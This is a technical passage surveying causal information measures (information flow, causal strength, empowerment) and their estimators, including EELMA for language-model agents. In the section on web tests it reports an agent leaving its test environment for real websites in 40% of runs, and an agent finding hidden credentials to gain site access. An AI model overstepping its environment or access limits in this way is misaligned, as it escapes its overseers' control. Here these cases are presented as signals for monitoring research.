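The first direction holds because, once someone has set $S$, a change in $A$ can reach only the variables on directed paths from $A$ that avoid $S$. If $B$ is not among them, the rules that determine $B$ do not involve $A$. For the other direction, suppose some directed path from $A$ to $B$ avoids $S$. Let each variable on that path copy the one before it, and let all other variables be coin tosses. Then $B$ depends on $A$, so causal independence does not hold for every choice of rules.

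A positive flow therefore guarantees a directed path from source to target that avoids the imposed variables. A common cause alone cannot produce a positive flow. This guarantee holds only for the exact value computed from a correct graph. An estimate from a short experiment can exceed zero by chance, and a graph that omits a common cause can give the wrong interventional probabilities.

A zero flow is weaker evidence, because the theorem requires independence under every possible set of rules and a system has only one. The effects of two routes may cancel under those rules, as in the diamond graph when nothing is imposed. An effect may also appear only when $S$ is set to a value that never occurs naturally, which gets no weight in the average.

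### Obtaining the interventional probabilities

The most direct method is an experiment. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) restates information flow as the ordinary mutual information between source and target when the experimenter sets $S$ and randomises $X$ with probabilities $p(x \mid do(s))$. To measure an agent's total effect, an experimenter can replace its actions with random ones that occur at the same frequencies, record what happens, and use any standard estimator of mutual information. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar protocol to measure how reliably an intervention is transmitted across a system's boundary. However, random actions can be costly or dangerous, for example if the agent controls a dam.

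If the rules of the system are known, the analyst can calculate the probabilities instead. For a program acting in a simulated world, this means running the simulator with the action overwritten. The simulator also gives outcomes for combinations of causes that never occur in normal operation, provided its rules are correct for them.

Without an experiment or a simulator, an analyst who knows the causal graph may still be able to use recorded data. Back-door adjustment requires a set of recorded variables $U$ that meets two conditions. No variable in $U$ may be an effect of $X$, whether direct or indirect, and $U$ must block every path between $X$ and $Y$ that begins with an arrow into $X$. Then

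$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\, p(u)$$

Raginsky notes that the analyst can check both conditions from the arrows, without knowing any probabilities. The direct causes of an action usually meet them, but another set may be easier to record.

If the agent in the lamp example follows the coin only nine times in ten, the lamp is lit in 10% of the logged steps when the button is up. To adjust for the coin, we average over heads and tails, which are equally likely. With the button up, the lamp is always lit after heads and always dark after tails, so $p(\text{lit} \mid do(\text{up}))$ is 50%. Button and lamp share 0.76 bits of mutual information in this log, while the flow is still 0.31 bits.

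The adjustment fails if the agent follows the coin every time, because the log then has no steps with the button up after heads. If a combination is merely rare, the analyst can still adjust, but needs a long log to estimate what follows it.

Lizier and Prokopenko encountered this limit in their experiment on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and update together by a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. From observations alone, they found an information flow of 0.523 bits per step from each cell to its right-hand neighbour. Complete transfer entropy was 0.521 bits with a history of one step but 0.193 with a history of 16, and apparent transfer entropy was 0.080 with the longer history. They then tested for an effect from two cells away. The automaton never produced some of the combinations the test required,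 so they had to use the update rule itself. They correctly found no effect.

When an agent's actions respond to earlier outcomes, the order of events can help separate the two directions of influence. *Directed Information* (2026) splits the mutual information between the full sequences of actions and outcomes into a forward part, from actions to outcomes, and a backward part, from earlier outcomes to actions. The backward part is Raginsky's gap between observing the actions and forcing them. This assumes there is no unrecorded common cause. Back-door adjustment has the same weakness whenever an unrecorded common cause leaves a back-door path open.

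### The objection of Janzing and colleagues

Janzing and colleagues argue that information flow does not measure the strength of an arrow in a causal graph. They base this on five postulates:

- If an arrow has zero strength, the graph without it must still fit the observed probabilities.
- If the whole graph is $X \to Y$, the strength of the arrow is $I(X;Y)$.
- The strength of $X \to Y$ depends only on how $Y$ responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
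- The strength of $X \to Y$ is at least the conditional mutual information of $X$ and $Y$ given the other direct causes of $Y$.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

The staircase light illustrates their counterexample. A person sets one switch, $Z$, by tossing a fair coin. A robot sets the other, $X$, to match it but makes a mistake 10% of the time. The light is on when the switches differ, so $Y = X \oplus Z$.

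With nothing imposed, the flow from $X$ to $Y$ is 0 bits, because the person's coin toss leaves the light on half the time whichever way someone sets the robot's switch. Yet a graph without the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ would not fit the data. It would imply that $X$ adds no information about the light once $Z$ is known, when in fact $X$ and $Z$ together determine whether the light is on. The flow therefore violates the postulate about arrows of zero strength.

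Imposing $Z$ gives a flow of 0.469 bits, the entropy of the robot's mistake, because the robot still makes a mistake 10% of the time and the light shows whether it did. Now suppose that the robot tosses the coin and the person copies it with a 10% error. The joint distribution is the same and the light works the same way, so by the third postulate the strength should not change. But imposing $Z$ no longer affects how the robot sets its switch, so the flow rises to 1 bit.

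To satisfy all five postulates, Janzing and colleagues treat arrows as wires. They cut the wire from $X$ to $Y$ and feed the open end with a random value that has the usual frequencies of $X$ but is independent of everything else. Causal strength is the difference between the actual joint distribution and the one after the cut, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average number of extra bits needed to record what actually happens with a code designed for the cut system. When $Y$ has two direct causes, $X$ and $Z$, the strength of the arrow from $X$ is

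$$\mathfrak{C}_{X \to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, p(y \mid x',z)}$$

In their example, a vaccine works less well for old people, who request it more often. Cutting the arrow from a person's decision to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random.

On the staircase, the two switches determine the light completely, but after the cut the light is on half the time, whatever the switches' positions. The fraction is always $1/\frac12$, so the causal strength is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues show that this total is the sum of the conditional mutual information, here 0.469 bits, and a second term, here 0.531 bits. The second term measures how much the cut changes the light's probabilities given only the position of the person's switch.

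| Measure, in bits | Robot copies person | Person copies robot |
|---|---|---|
| Flow from robot's switch to light | 0 | 0 |
| The same flow with person's switch imposed | 0.469 | 1 |
| Conditional mutual information given person's switch | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Causal strength of the arrow from robot's switch | 1 | 1 |

### The case for keeping information flow

Janzing and colleagues say that the right measure may depend on its purpose, and they do not claim that measures that violate their postulates are inappropriate. Their postulates concern arrows, while information flow relates variables. On the staircase, 0 bits correctly describes how the light responds to the robot's switch while the person keeps tossing a coin. The switch still affects the light, and an analyst can detect this by also computing the flow with the target's other causes imposed.

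Information flow measures total effects better than causal strength does. If the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancelled, taking it would make no difference to the risk, and the flow from pill to thrombosis would be 0 bits. Schamberg and colleagues point out that causal strength cannot give this result. By the last postulate, the joint strength of all the arrows can be zero only if the strength of each is zero. Causal strength also counts each copy of the same information separately. If ten machines copy an agent's single coin toss, the ten arrows have a joint strength of 10 bits, while the flow from the agent to all ten machines is 1 bit. The agent made only one binary choice, though the larger number may be useful for finding out how many machines the agent affected.

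For direct effects, information flow and causal strength are closer than the dispute suggests. Schamberg and colleagues prove that when the imposed variable lies on a route from source to target, both measures are averages of the same quantity. Information flow weights the source and the imposed variable as if they were independent, whereas causal strength weights each combination by how often it occurs. The second mechanism in Ay and Polani's mediated example shows the difference, although there the imposed variable only shares a cause with the source. The flow is 0.31 bits and the causal strength is 0.415 bits, because causal strength gives no weight to the case in which $X$ and $Y$ disagree, which never occurs. Causal strength still requires data on unobserved combinations, since its formula includes the outcome for every value $x'$ alongside each $z$.

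Ay (2020), one of the measure's inventors, raises a more general doubt in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*: because an intervention disturbs the system, it is unclear how well the result describes the system when nobody intervenes. Ay proposes a measure that requires no intervention. It merges values of an input if the output responds to them identically whatever the other inputs are, then computes the mutual information between the merged values and the output. For example, if two inputs always agree and the output copies only one of them, the other input can have 1 bit of ordinary mutual information with the output but 0 bits under Ay's measure.

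According to Ay, the new measure satisfies the postulates of Janzing and colleagues, and the contributions of successive inputs add up to the total mutual information. But deciding which values to merge requires knowing how the output would respond to every combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur. Ay also defines the measure only for several inputs that feed a single output, so it cannot yet be used to trace the effects of an agent's action through a network of later events.

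## Measuring potential influence with empowerment

The last section described a lamp that either an agent's button or a coin toss can light. If the agent presses only once in a hundred steps, the information flow from button to lamp is about 0.01 bits. Empowerment instead measures what the agent could do by pressing as often as it liked. It uses the same interventional probabilities as information flow, but replaces the agent's own action frequencies with whichever frequencies give the most bits:

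$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \sum_a p(a) \sum_s p(s \mid do(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(s \mid do(a'))}$$

Here $a$ is an action and $s$ is a later sensor reading. This maximum is the capacity of the channel from actions to readings. For the lamp, this capacity is 0.32 bits, which the agent would reach by pressing 60% of the time.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed empowerment as an alternative to utility functions that a designer has to tune for each case. Salge and colleagues illustrate the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. An agent that moves towards states of high empowerment keeps its options open in the same way.

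The original definition counts an effect only if it reaches the agent's own sensors. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), by the same three researchers, describes this quantity as the options that are both available and visible to an organism. An analyst concerned about side effects can instead use later states of the world as the output, as several recent papers do.

### Variants of the definition

One-step empowerment uses a single action as the input and the next reading as the output. For $n$-step empowerment, the input is a sequence of $n$ actions and the output is the reading after the last action.

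The answer also depends on what the calculation assumes about the starting state. Suppose each press toggles a lamp that is equally likely to start lit or dark. For someone who doesn't know how it started, pressing and not pressing both leave the lamp lit half the time, so the empowerment is 0 bits. For someone who does know, the button determines the outcome, and the empowerment is 1 bit. The first figure is context-free empowerment. The second is state-dependent empowerment, which the analyst can average over the states $r$ of the world:

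$$\mathfrak{E}(R) = \sum_r p(r) \max_{p(a)} I(A; S \mid R=r)$$

Partial knowledge $K$ of the state gives a figure in between. If an indicator shows the lamp's starting state but is wrong 10% of the time, an agent that relies on it has 0.53 bits. Salge and colleagues give the general rule:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R)$$

Another choice is whether the agent fixes all its actions in advance (open-loop) or can let later actions respond to earlier readings (closed-loop). Suppose a robot must wait one step before setting a lamp's switch, and during that step a coin toss decides whether the switch works normally or in reverse. If the robot has to fix its actions in advance, it has 0 bits of empowerment over the lamp. If it can check the wiring first, it can follow either of two plans, "end with the lamp lit" or "end with it dark", and has 1 bit. *The Geometry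 of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses plans of this kind, called skills, as the channel's input.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information instead. Over $T$ steps they maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1, \dots, A_t;\, S_t \mid S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

over all rules for choosing each action from what has happened so far. Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$. The sum counts influence over the whole course of events, so it is never smaller than the open-loop figure. It cannot exceed $T \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most settings. In a deterministic world it makes none, because the agent could have worked out every reading in advance.

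### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, an action leaves no uncertainty about its outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, which makes empowerment the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 (\text{number of distinguishable reachable states})$$

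An agent on a three-by-three grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and it senses its own position. A wall separates the left column from the middle one, with a gap in the bottom row. A move into a wall or off the grid has no effect. From the centre, the agent can move up, down or right, or stay where it is, so it has four possible squares after one step and its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. From the top left corner, it can only move down or stay, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit.

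| Starting square | 1 step | 2 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, with wall | 2 squares, 1 bit | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |
| Centre, with wall | 4 squares, 2 bits | 7 squares, 2.81 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |
| Top left, no wall | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 6 squares, 2.58 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |
| Centre, no wall | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |

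The result depends heavily on the horizon. With six steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so empowerment no longer depends on the wall or the starting position. With one step, it depends only on obstacles right beside the agent. Klyubin and colleagues mapped a maze of ten by ten squares with a horizon of five steps, and empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 reachable squares. Squares with high empowerment tended to be close, on average, to the rest of the maze. That relation fails when something important lies beyond the horizon. In another grid that Salge and colleagues discuss, a box that the agent could push did not affect the empowerment of squares that were too far away for the agent to reach it.

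Ji and colleagues found that the horizon had a similar effect in a grid of two rooms joined by a door. With a short horizon, empowerment was high at the door and in the middle of each room. With a longer horizon, it was highest around the door, where the agent could enter either room.

The choice of sensor can matter as much. When the agent in the box experiment could push the box but not sense it, its empowerment was the same on every square. When it could also sense the box, its empowerment was higher on squares near the box, even though it had no more power over the box than before. Two routes to the same square could leave the box in different places, and the agent could now sense the difference. Empowerment measured through an agent's own sensors therefore leaves out any effects the agent can't sense.

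Too much detail in the output is also a problem. If the output includes a log of the agent's actions, every action sequence leads to a different state, and empowerment is $n \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$ everywhere, even for an agent in a locked room. The output should therefore contain the variables the analyst cares about and leave out mere records of the agent's actions.

The set of actions needs similar care, since an agent may lack the resources for some actions it could otherwise take. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines feasible empowerment as the capacity over only the action sequences that fit the agent's budget. If a move in the grid uses one unit of battery and the agent has one unit left, its two-step empowerment at the centre falls from 2.81 to 2 bits.

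### Noisy outcomes and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When actions have uncertain outcomes, counting no longer works, because some outcomes overlap. The standard method for finding the capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a guess at the best action frequencies and improves it repeatedly:

1. Give every action a positive probability $p_0(a)$, usually the same for all.
2. For each action, calculate how far its outcomes differ from the average outcome under the current probabilities:
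$$d_k(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid do(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'} p_k(a')\, p(s \mid do(a'))}$$
3. Shift probability towards the actions with the most distinctive outcomes:
$$p_{k+1}(a) = \frac{p_k(a)\, 2^{d_k(a)}}{\sum_{a'} p_k(a')\, 2^{d_k(a')}}$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate $\sum_a p_k(a)\, d_k(a)$ hardly changes.

With natural logarithms, the 2 in the third step becomes $e$. An action that starts with probability 0 always keeps that probability, which is why the first step excludes starting probabilities of 0.

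The lamp at the start of this section makes a channel with two inputs and two outputs. With the button down, the lamp is always lit. With the button up, it is lit half the time. The algorithm runs as follows:

| Updates | Probability of pressing | $d$ for pressing | $d$ for not pressing | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
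| 2 | 0.559 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The first row reproduces the information flow of an agent that presses half the time. Pressing has the more distinctive outcome, so its probability rises until both actions have the same $d$. The capacity always lies between the current estimate and the largest $d$ in the row. After three updates, the analyst knows it is between 0.321 and 0.345 bits and can stop if that is close enough.

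Noise also means that a state with less empowerment can be the better place for an agent to wait before it learns what the rewards are. Ji and colleagues prove that, in a world with finitely many states and random rewards that favour no state in advance, empowerment sets a minimum on how much the agent gains, on average, by choosing its best skill once it knows the rewards. The actual gain can be larger than this minimum, so more empowerment does not guarantee better preparation.

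For example, suppose that in one state the agent can reliably choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In another state it can choose among three, but it gets the outcome it aims for only 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so its empowerment is 0.66 bits. If the value of each outcome is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best choice is worth 0.56 on average in the first state and 0.59 in the second.

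In continuous worlds, an agent may be able to choose among, and tell apart, any number of outcomes that all lie within a tiny distance of each other. Its empowerment then grows without bound, even though which outcome it chooses makes almost no difference to any reward that varies smoothly.

### Approximations for large systems

The number of $n$-step action sequences grows as $|\mathcal{A}|^n$ (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). With five actions and ten steps, there are almost ten million. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most, extends each from the state where it ends, and repeats the process. It can miss options that follow a discarded sequence.

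In a continuous system without noise, empowerment can be infinite, for the same reason that transfer entropy can be. The analyst therefore has to assume some noise, and the number of bits depends on how much. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that this choice doesn't change the ranking of states. If the noise is small and the same size everywhere, it lowers every state's empowerment by the same amount. For a single real-valued outcome, halving the noise adds 1 bit to every state's empowerment.

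Sorting continuous values into bins also makes empowerment finite, but it can make equivalent states appear to have different empowerment. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line by 0.2 per step, with positions rounded to whole numbers. At 1.5 it can reach two different bins and seems to have 1 bit of empowerment, while at 1.0 it seems to have none, although the line is the same everywhere. If the bins are very small and there are few samples, every action appears to have its own outcome, so every state gets the maximum empowerment.

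#### Linear responses and water-filling

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, set out a faster approximation in four steps:

1. Work out what the system would do if the agent did nothing, and treat actions as small pushes whose effects add up in proportion to their size.
2. Assume that the actions follow a normal distribution.
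3. Add noise to the sensor.
4. Limit the average power of the actions to $P$ and divide that power among the directions in which they can move the outcome.

If the noise has variance 1 in each direction, the result is

$$\mathfrak{E} \approx \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P} \; \sum_i \tfrac12 \log_2 (1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response in direction $i$ and $P_i$ is the power that goes into it. The formula that Salge and colleagues print has $\sigma_i$ without the square, which is a slip. The last step uses a method called water-filling. It gives power to the strongest direction first and turns to weaker ones once further power in the strongest brings no more than they would.

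The power limit can determine which of two states has higher empowerment. Suppose that in state X the agent can push the system in only one direction, with $\sigma^2 = 4$, and that in state Y it can push in two, each with $\sigma^2 = 2$. With $P = 0.5$, X has 0.79 bits of empowerment and Y has 0.58. With $P = 4$, X has 2.04 bits and Y has 2.32. Salge and colleagues report such a reversal for a simulated pendulum. A controller that sought empowerment usually swung the pendulum upright, but with a more powerful motor it could leave the pendulum hanging. Anyone who reports empowerment by this method should therefore state the power limit and whether the ranking holds at other limits.

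The assumption of proportional effects hides sudden changes in what an agent can do, such as when it comes within reach of a box. It also bases the estimate on a future in which the agent does nothing. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the response around the actions the agent plans to take. The paper tests both versions on a simulated hopping robot that had fallen over. With the standard version, the estimate swung wildly and then dropped, and the robot did not recover. With the new version, the estimate stayed steady, and the robot got into a stable crouch.

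Shah and colleagues count other agents' actions as noise, which reduces an agent's empowerment. The same robot would have fewer bits of empowerment in a busy warehouse than in an empty one, so the measurement depends partly on assumptions about how other agents behave.

#### Variational lower bounds

Another family of methods trains a neural network to guess the agent's action from its outcome. For any guessing rule $q(a \mid s)$,

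$$I(A;S) \ge H(A) + \sum_{a,s} p(a)\, p(s \mid do(a)) \log_2 q(a \mid s)$$

The two sides are equal when $q$ gives the true probability of each action given the outcome. Training improves $q$ and the action frequencies together, so the right-hand side rises towards the empowerment. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* reviews versions of this method for both open-loop and closed-loop empowerment.

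The bound can fall below the true value but not above it. If a button fully controls a lamp and the agent presses it half the time, the true value is 1 bit. A network that always gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 yields 0.85 bits, and a network that has learned nothing yields 0 bits. A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent has little potential influence or that the network predicts its actions poorly, which is a risk for anyone who plans to penalise empowerment. Training may also fail to find the best action frequencies, which lowers the estimate further.

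Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, avoid the search over action frequencies. They train one network to predict the next reading from the current one and a second network that also receives the action, and they reward the agent for the gap between the two prediction errors. Under three assumptions about the networks, raising this reward also raises $I(A_t; S_{t+1} \mid S_t)$ under the agent's own behaviour. This quantity cannot exceed the agent's one-step empowerment. Skipping the search makes the method practical, but the method measures the influence the agent has under its current behaviour rather than the most it could have.

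### Control that an agent could have, believes it has and uses

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, draw two distinctions that are often missed when people use the word "empowerment". Empowerment is objective if it is calculated from the outcome probabilities of the real world, and subjective if it is calculated from those in the agent's beliefs. It is potential if the agent may choose its actions freely, and actual if the agent may choose only according to its preferences. A footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the footballer's wish to score leaves only one option, so the actual empowerment is small.

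| Question | Outcome probabilities | Action frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| What control could the agent have? | real | the best possible |
| What control does it believe it has? | the agent's beliefs | the best possible |
| What control does it use? | real | those of its own policy |

An agent can overestimate or underestimate its own empowerment. In the earlier example, a coin controls both the agent's button presses and the lamp, so the button has no effect. If the agent learned about the world only from its own log, it would believe it had 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp, although its objective empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that has never tried a working button may believe it has less empowerment than it does.

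Wilson and colleagues give the example of a maze with cheese on the left or the right, with equal odds, and an electric shock on the other side. The agent can go left, go right or look at a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, going left and going right both lead to cheese or a shock with equal odds, so they count as one action. Looking at the cue is a second distinguishable action, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. Once the agent has gone left or right, it has to stay there, so its empowerment is 0 bits. After looking at the cue, it expects a different observation from each of its three actions, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

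The cue improves the agent's knowledge of the state without changing what it can do in the maze. This raises its subjective empowerment from $\mathfrak{E}(K)$ to $\mathfrak{E}(R)$ in the earlier inequality. An observer who knew where the cheese was would have put the agent's empowerment at 1.58 bits from the start. So when an agent's subjective empowerment rises, the agent may have gained new powers or only found out about powers it already had.

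In this maze, an agent that likes cheese always looks at the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is 0 bits throughout. Like information flow, actual empowerment misses control that an agent exercises in a fixed way.

Ji and colleagues use the term effective empowerment for the mutual information that a given set of skills achieves. They illustrate how it differs from potential empowerment with two agents on a mountain. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there. One that maximises effective empowerment walks down, taking a different trail for each skill. A measure of actual influence would not count the options open to the first agent.

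### Estimates for language model agents

Language model agents act by writing text, for example to operate a website, and they receive text in return. The number of possible actions and observations is far too large for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed an estimator for this setting called EELMA. It estimates

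$$I(A_t; S_* \mid S_t)$$

averaged over the states that the agent visits. $S_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, with short delays more likely than long ones. The formula contains no maximum, and the actions come from the agent's own policy. Song and colleagues call the result effective empowerment. It is close to a transfer entropy from the agent's actions to its surroundings, and further from the capacity that Klyubin and colleagues defined.

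EELMA first uses a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get similar lists. It then trains networks to pick out the observation that came later from among observations taken from other runs. The networks score each candidate twice, first using only the current observation and then also using the action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. Each score comes from a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low, and it is sometimes negative.

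#### Tests in games

Song and colleagues checked the method on text versions of two games whose true empowerment they could calculate: a five-by-five grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. Estimated and true values for individual states had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When they varied the wording used to describe the same grid states, counting outcomes directly gave a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for EELMA.

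They also compared effective empowerment with the capacity, which they could still compute for these games. With more boxes or disks, the agents used a smaller share of the influence the game allowed. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The rules, and therefore the available influence, had not changed, so these drops reflect how the agents played.

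#### Tests on websites and tools

The next test used WebArena, a set of copied websites on which agents carry out tasks. The four models dated from 2024 and 2025 and were much weaker than current ones. GPT-4o had the highest estimates on every site, from 0.46 to 0.71 bits. On three of the four sites, estimates rose with task performance, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, though each was based on only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relation, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

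Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the copy of Reddit but had a fairly high empowerment estimate, because in 40% of its runs it left the copy and went to outside websites such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this score as artificially inflated. It does overstate the model's skill, but an agent that leaves its test environment has reached more of the world, and a monitor should react to that.

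The other failure came from a test of customer service agents that use software tools. On airline tasks, estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, they fell with model size. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message, and EELMA counted the messages as different outcomes. As with the action log, the output contained details that distinguished the messages but made no difference to any customer.

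#### Detecting a gain in access

Song and colleagues also tested whether the estimator could detect when an agent gains access to something. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. Most of the evidence comes from the passwords, since the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant. The estimator's main attraction for monitoring is that nobody had to specify that logging in mattered. But it had learned from runs in which agents logged in, so this result does not show that it would flag a kind of access no agent had yet used.

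A common cause can also inflate these estimates. Song and colleagues condition on the current state, but not on the agent's goal or memory, both of which affect its present and later actions. Suppose an agent writes "I will go left" and then goes left. The sentence helps predict where the agent ends up, so it gets a positive score even if writing it changed nothing. An analyst with access to the test environment could check for this by randomising some of the agent's actions.

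## Testing whether a measure mistakes correlation for influence

If a common cause produces both an action and an event, an estimator fitted to the agent's log can wrongly count the event as an effect of the action. We can test which measures have the same problem by applying them to systems so small that the right answer is obvious.

### A decoy button and a working one

In each of four systems, an agent either presses a button or doesn't at every step, and a lamp is either lit or dark one step later. In one system, the agent presses the button exactly when a fair coin lands heads, and the coin, not the button, controls the lamp. In the other three, the button controls the lamp, and the agent presses it at random with probability 0.5, at random with probability 0.9, or at every step.

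| System | Transfer entropy | Information flow | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy button | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Working button, pressed half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Working button, pressed 90% of the time | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Working button, always pressed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each step is independent of the steps before it, so the lamp's past doesn't help to predict its next state. Transfer entropy is then simply the mutual information between press and lamp, and every entry in the table comes from a single formula:

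$$\sum_a w(a) \sum_y r(y \mid a) \log_2 \frac{r(y \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} w(a')\, r(y \mid a')}$$

For transfer entropy, the weight $w(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$, and $r(y \mid a)$ is the observed probability $p(y \mid a)$. Information flow keeps the same weights but uses $p(y \mid do(a))$ for $r(y \mid a)$. Empowerment also uses $p(y \mid do(a))$, but with the weights that give the most bits. Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022) write transfer entropy and information flow as the same conditional mutual information under different joint distributions in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation*. Smirnov's *Information transfers and flows in Markov chains as dynamical causal effects* derives both as members of a family of 11 measures.

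With the decoy, an observer finds the lamp lit after every press and dark otherwise. The lamp is lit half the time overall, so each observation contributes $\log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} = 1$ bit to the transfer entropy. If someone else sets the button, the lamp is lit half the time whichever way they set it. The fraction is then always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the information flow is 0 bits. This holds for any weights, so empowerment is also 0 bits.

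With the working button, $p(y \mid a)$ and $p(y \mid do(a))$ are the same, because the button and the lamp have no common cause. The lamp shows exactly what the agent did, so the formula gives the entropy of the agent's choice. If the agent presses with probability $q$, that is

$$h(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q) \log_2 (1-q)$$

The value of $h(q)$ is 1 bit for $q = 0.5$, $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469$ bits for $q = 0.9$, and 0 bits for $q = 1$. Empowerment is the maximum of $h(q)$ over all $q$, so it is 1 bit however often the agent actually presses.

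Transfer entropy and information flow differ only in the row for the decoy, so testing an estimator of influence only on working buttons would not reveal that it responds to correlation.

James and colleagues criticise transfer entropy, but their examples concern how to divide credit among causes that all have an effect. They still write that a nonzero value "certainly implies a kind of influence". The decoy is a counterexample if influence means that changing the button would change the lamp.

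Ranking variables by how much observing them reduces uncertainty about an outcome can also put a variable with no effect above one that has an effect. In an example from *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, the outcome is the sum of a fair coin toss, counted as 0 or 1, and an independent variable that equals 1 a quarter of the time. A third variable closely follows the coin but has no effect on the outcome. Observing this third variable usually lowers the uncertainty about the outcome from 1.41 bits to between 0.8 and 0.9, but setting it leaves the uncertainty at 1.41 bits. Setting the independent variable, which does affect the outcome, lowers the uncertainty only to 1 bit.

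*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that neither knowledge of an outcome nor control over it guarantees the other. An agent that sees $n$ random bits perfectly, but whose actions have no effect, has zero empowerment. An agent that never sees those bits but can set $m$ others has $m$ bits of empowerment over the ones it sets, and still knows nothing about the $n$ random bits.

### Agents that act in a fixed way

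The last three systems have the same button and wire and differ only in the agent's habits. As those habits become more regular, transfer entropy and information flow fall from 1 bit to 0. Yet an agent that always holds the button down keeps the lamp lit, and the lamp would go dark if the agent let go.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term on-policy empowerment for the mutual information that an agent's own behaviour achieves. For the agent that presses nine times in ten, this is 0.469 bits. Training can raise an agent's on-policy empowerment but cannot change the true empowerment of a given state, so researchers who say they trained an agent to maximise empowerment may mean the on-policy quantity.

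The result also depends on which behaviours the analyst allows in the maximum. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) writes Klyubin and colleagues' definition as a maximum over a stated set of action distributions. The 1 bit in the table assumes that the agent that always presses could have done otherwise. If the set contains only the agent's actual habit, its "empowerment" is 0 bits.

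Weights can be lopsided for reasons other than the agent's preferences. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. The empowerment is 1 bit, but equal weights on all 100 actions give a mutual information of only $h(0.01) = 0.08$ bits, because most of the weight goes to actions that do the same thing.

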